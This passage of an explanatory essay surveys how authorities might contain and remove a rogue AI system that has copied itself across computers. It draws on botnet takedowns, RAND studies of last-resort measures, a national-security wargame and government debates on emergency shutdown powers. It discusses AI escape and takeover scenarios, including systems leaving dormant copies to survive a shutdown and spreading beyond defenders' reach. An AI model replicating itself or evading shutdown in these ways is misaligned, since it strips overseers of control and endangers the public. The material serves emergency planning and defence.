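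This reasoning applies only to running copies, because cutting a computer's power stops the model but does not delete its weights. For this reason, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into two stages: containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and "threat neutralization", which removes it. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the emergency measures before the second stage is complete could undo the containment, because copies may restart as power and connections return. A system that expected a shutdown might also have left dormant copies behind. Replacing the affected computers and networks would make removal nearly certain, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

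Rogue copies are harder to find if the model is open-weight. Defenders could search for the model's weights file, but many people may have the same file for ordinary reasons, so finding it on a computer would not prove that a rogue copy had run there. Even after a complete clean-up, anyone could download the model and build another worm.

### What worked against botnets

Most botnets receive commands from a limited number of control servers. Investigators can get court orders to seize those servers, or the web addresses that lead to them. Network operators can then redirect traffic from the infected machines to a server that the investigators run, so the investigators can identify whose computers need cleaning.

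The takedown of Emotet shows how well seizing a malicious program's servers can work. Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries, coordinated by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, took control of several hundred of its servers. According to the US Justice Department, Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers since the previous April. Police then used the servers to send those computers an update that removed the program on 25 April 2021.

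The update did not remove other malicious programs that Emotet had installed. In November 2021, Emotet came back when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it. TrickBot had survived a 2020 attempt by Microsoft, acting under a US court order, to disable its servers.

The computers infected by Emotet depended on servers that police could seize. Full copies of an AI system would not depend on such servers, so removing them would be more like the long clean-up after the Conficker worm. Lightweight copies are closer to an ordinary botnet, because defenders can stop them by cutting off their access to the model they use.

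Banks and payment companies could also freeze the money of a system that rents its hardware. The system would then lose those machines unless it had other funds, but freezing accounts would not stop copies on hijacked computers. Nobody has yet had to try these measures against a spreading AI system.

### How far to go

Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response, matched to the severity of the incident. The mildest stays within a single data centre. The next includes shutting down cloud regions and disconnecting networks. In the most severe, governments would shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic harm to people in order to prevent something worse.

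The approach should also depend on whether a system is working against the people trying to stop it. For an accident, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. If a system resists, each measure should stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

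The best time to act would be soon after an escape, while the system still depends on a few computers that people can identify. After that, the authorities may not be able to reach the machines it uses. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to call for shutting down just two or three data centres, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is probably in many places.

### Three last resorts

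*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone if a system had already spread around the world.

A nuclear weapon exploded at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which sends high voltages through wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. A series of these explosions could in theory disable the computers and power grids the system runs on.

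Nobody can know how much equipment the pulses would destroy without setting one off. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of a pulse to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the best-shielded buildings. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

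Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions could wreck the electricity and communications that people need to survive and to fight the system. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. If people knew which data centres the system was using, they could cut the power to them instead.

**A global internet shutdown.** Disconnecting the internet could stop copies from spreading further and from coordinating with one another. Vermeer looked at three ways of doing it:

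- The largest network operators could stop telling other networks how to reach them, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all these operators at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's root name servers could shut them down. These servers underpin the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. Nine of the 12 organisations are based in the United States, but other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups might work for another day. An AI system could also use the numbers directly.
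- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 of these exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

Any of these shutdowns would disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and the military. It would not delete any copies of the system, and a full copy could keep running on a disconnected machine. People would also have to organise the removal without the internet, a difficulty that delayed repairs during the Morris worm.

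Vermeer describes two kinds of tool for fighting a rogue AI system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the system needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the system and delete them. Shoch and Hupp's worm watcher was an early, simple example of the second kind, but it worked on machines designed to accept its commands.

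Both tools would have to break into other people's computers, so their makers could end up with a second system they could not control. Restricting the hunter would make it safer but might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue system. Its makers could give it entire data centres, a large advantage over a rogue system that had only the machines it could take over. Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative but thinks they are more likely to work than the other two options.

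Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective answer, which makes planning and prevention more important. But this conclusion assumes a system that threatens humanity and can survive without human maintainers, which no known system can do. The paper also leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network, and anything that would need lengthy negotiation with other countries. These measures are the most likely to help against a system like those in the 2026 replication experiments.

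### A rehearsal in Washington

Even with suitable tools, officials would have to decide when to use them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency that tested how they might decide. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025 with different groups, 50 people in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. The participants played the president's senior national security advisers.

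The story begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

In the first part, participants wanted very different things depending on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
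|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI system | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so participants wanted a way to identify an attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

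Real investigators may not get an answer within a week. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it in July 2026 until OpenAI, which had its own records of them, came forward. A system running on stolen machines might have no owner with records who could do the same. Investigators could also identify the model and still not know whether a government had released it.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the rogue AI system had spread so far. They asked for infrastructure that could keep working during an attack, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and secure communications that did not rely on compromised networks. They also wanted a detailed plan, a list of what to disconnect first, and a channel to China set up in advance. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted civilians to help by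 destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise is better evidence about gaps in preparation than about how a real outbreak would go. Each run lasted two hours, and RAND decided in advance that the system would spread worldwide within a week. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their shared emphasis on planning ahead does not come from three independent groups.

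### What governments have prepared

Governments have begun to rehearse AI emergencies, but mostly ones that people cause. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held an exercise on AI-related security incidents in 2024 and planned to turn the lessons into a guide for sharing information with companies, according to SecurityWeek. In July 2026, members of Congress practised responding to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a simulated crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). These exercises help governments prepare for any large attack, but they assume an opponent that a government can threaten or negotiate with.

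The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes a participant in a crisis simulation who said there was "no plan, no manual" for the simulated situations. AI companies are also rehearsing, partly for their own sake. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays an Axios report that senior leaders are practising for a political backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack.

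The most public debate about emergency powers has been in Britain. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel later proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems running in them (*Alex Sobel's amendment*). In early September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for similar powers (Kelly 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

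The government rejected the idea within days. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC, the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. That is a good objection to relying on a national switch to keep people from using a model. It is weaker when copies are already running in British data centres, because shutting those down would remove some of the copies and might protect nearby systems. To stop a worldwide spread, though, many countries would have to use such powers at about the same time.

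In October, the government proposed a different power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections might help officials spot a dangerous model before it spread, but they would not remove copies from other people's computers.

A government with the powers and a plan would still need to know when to use them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also at RAND, found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Officials who waited for certainty could miss the period when the system was still on a few known machines. If they acted on every alarm, an ordinary cyberattack or software fault would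 sometimes lead them to shut down services that people needed.
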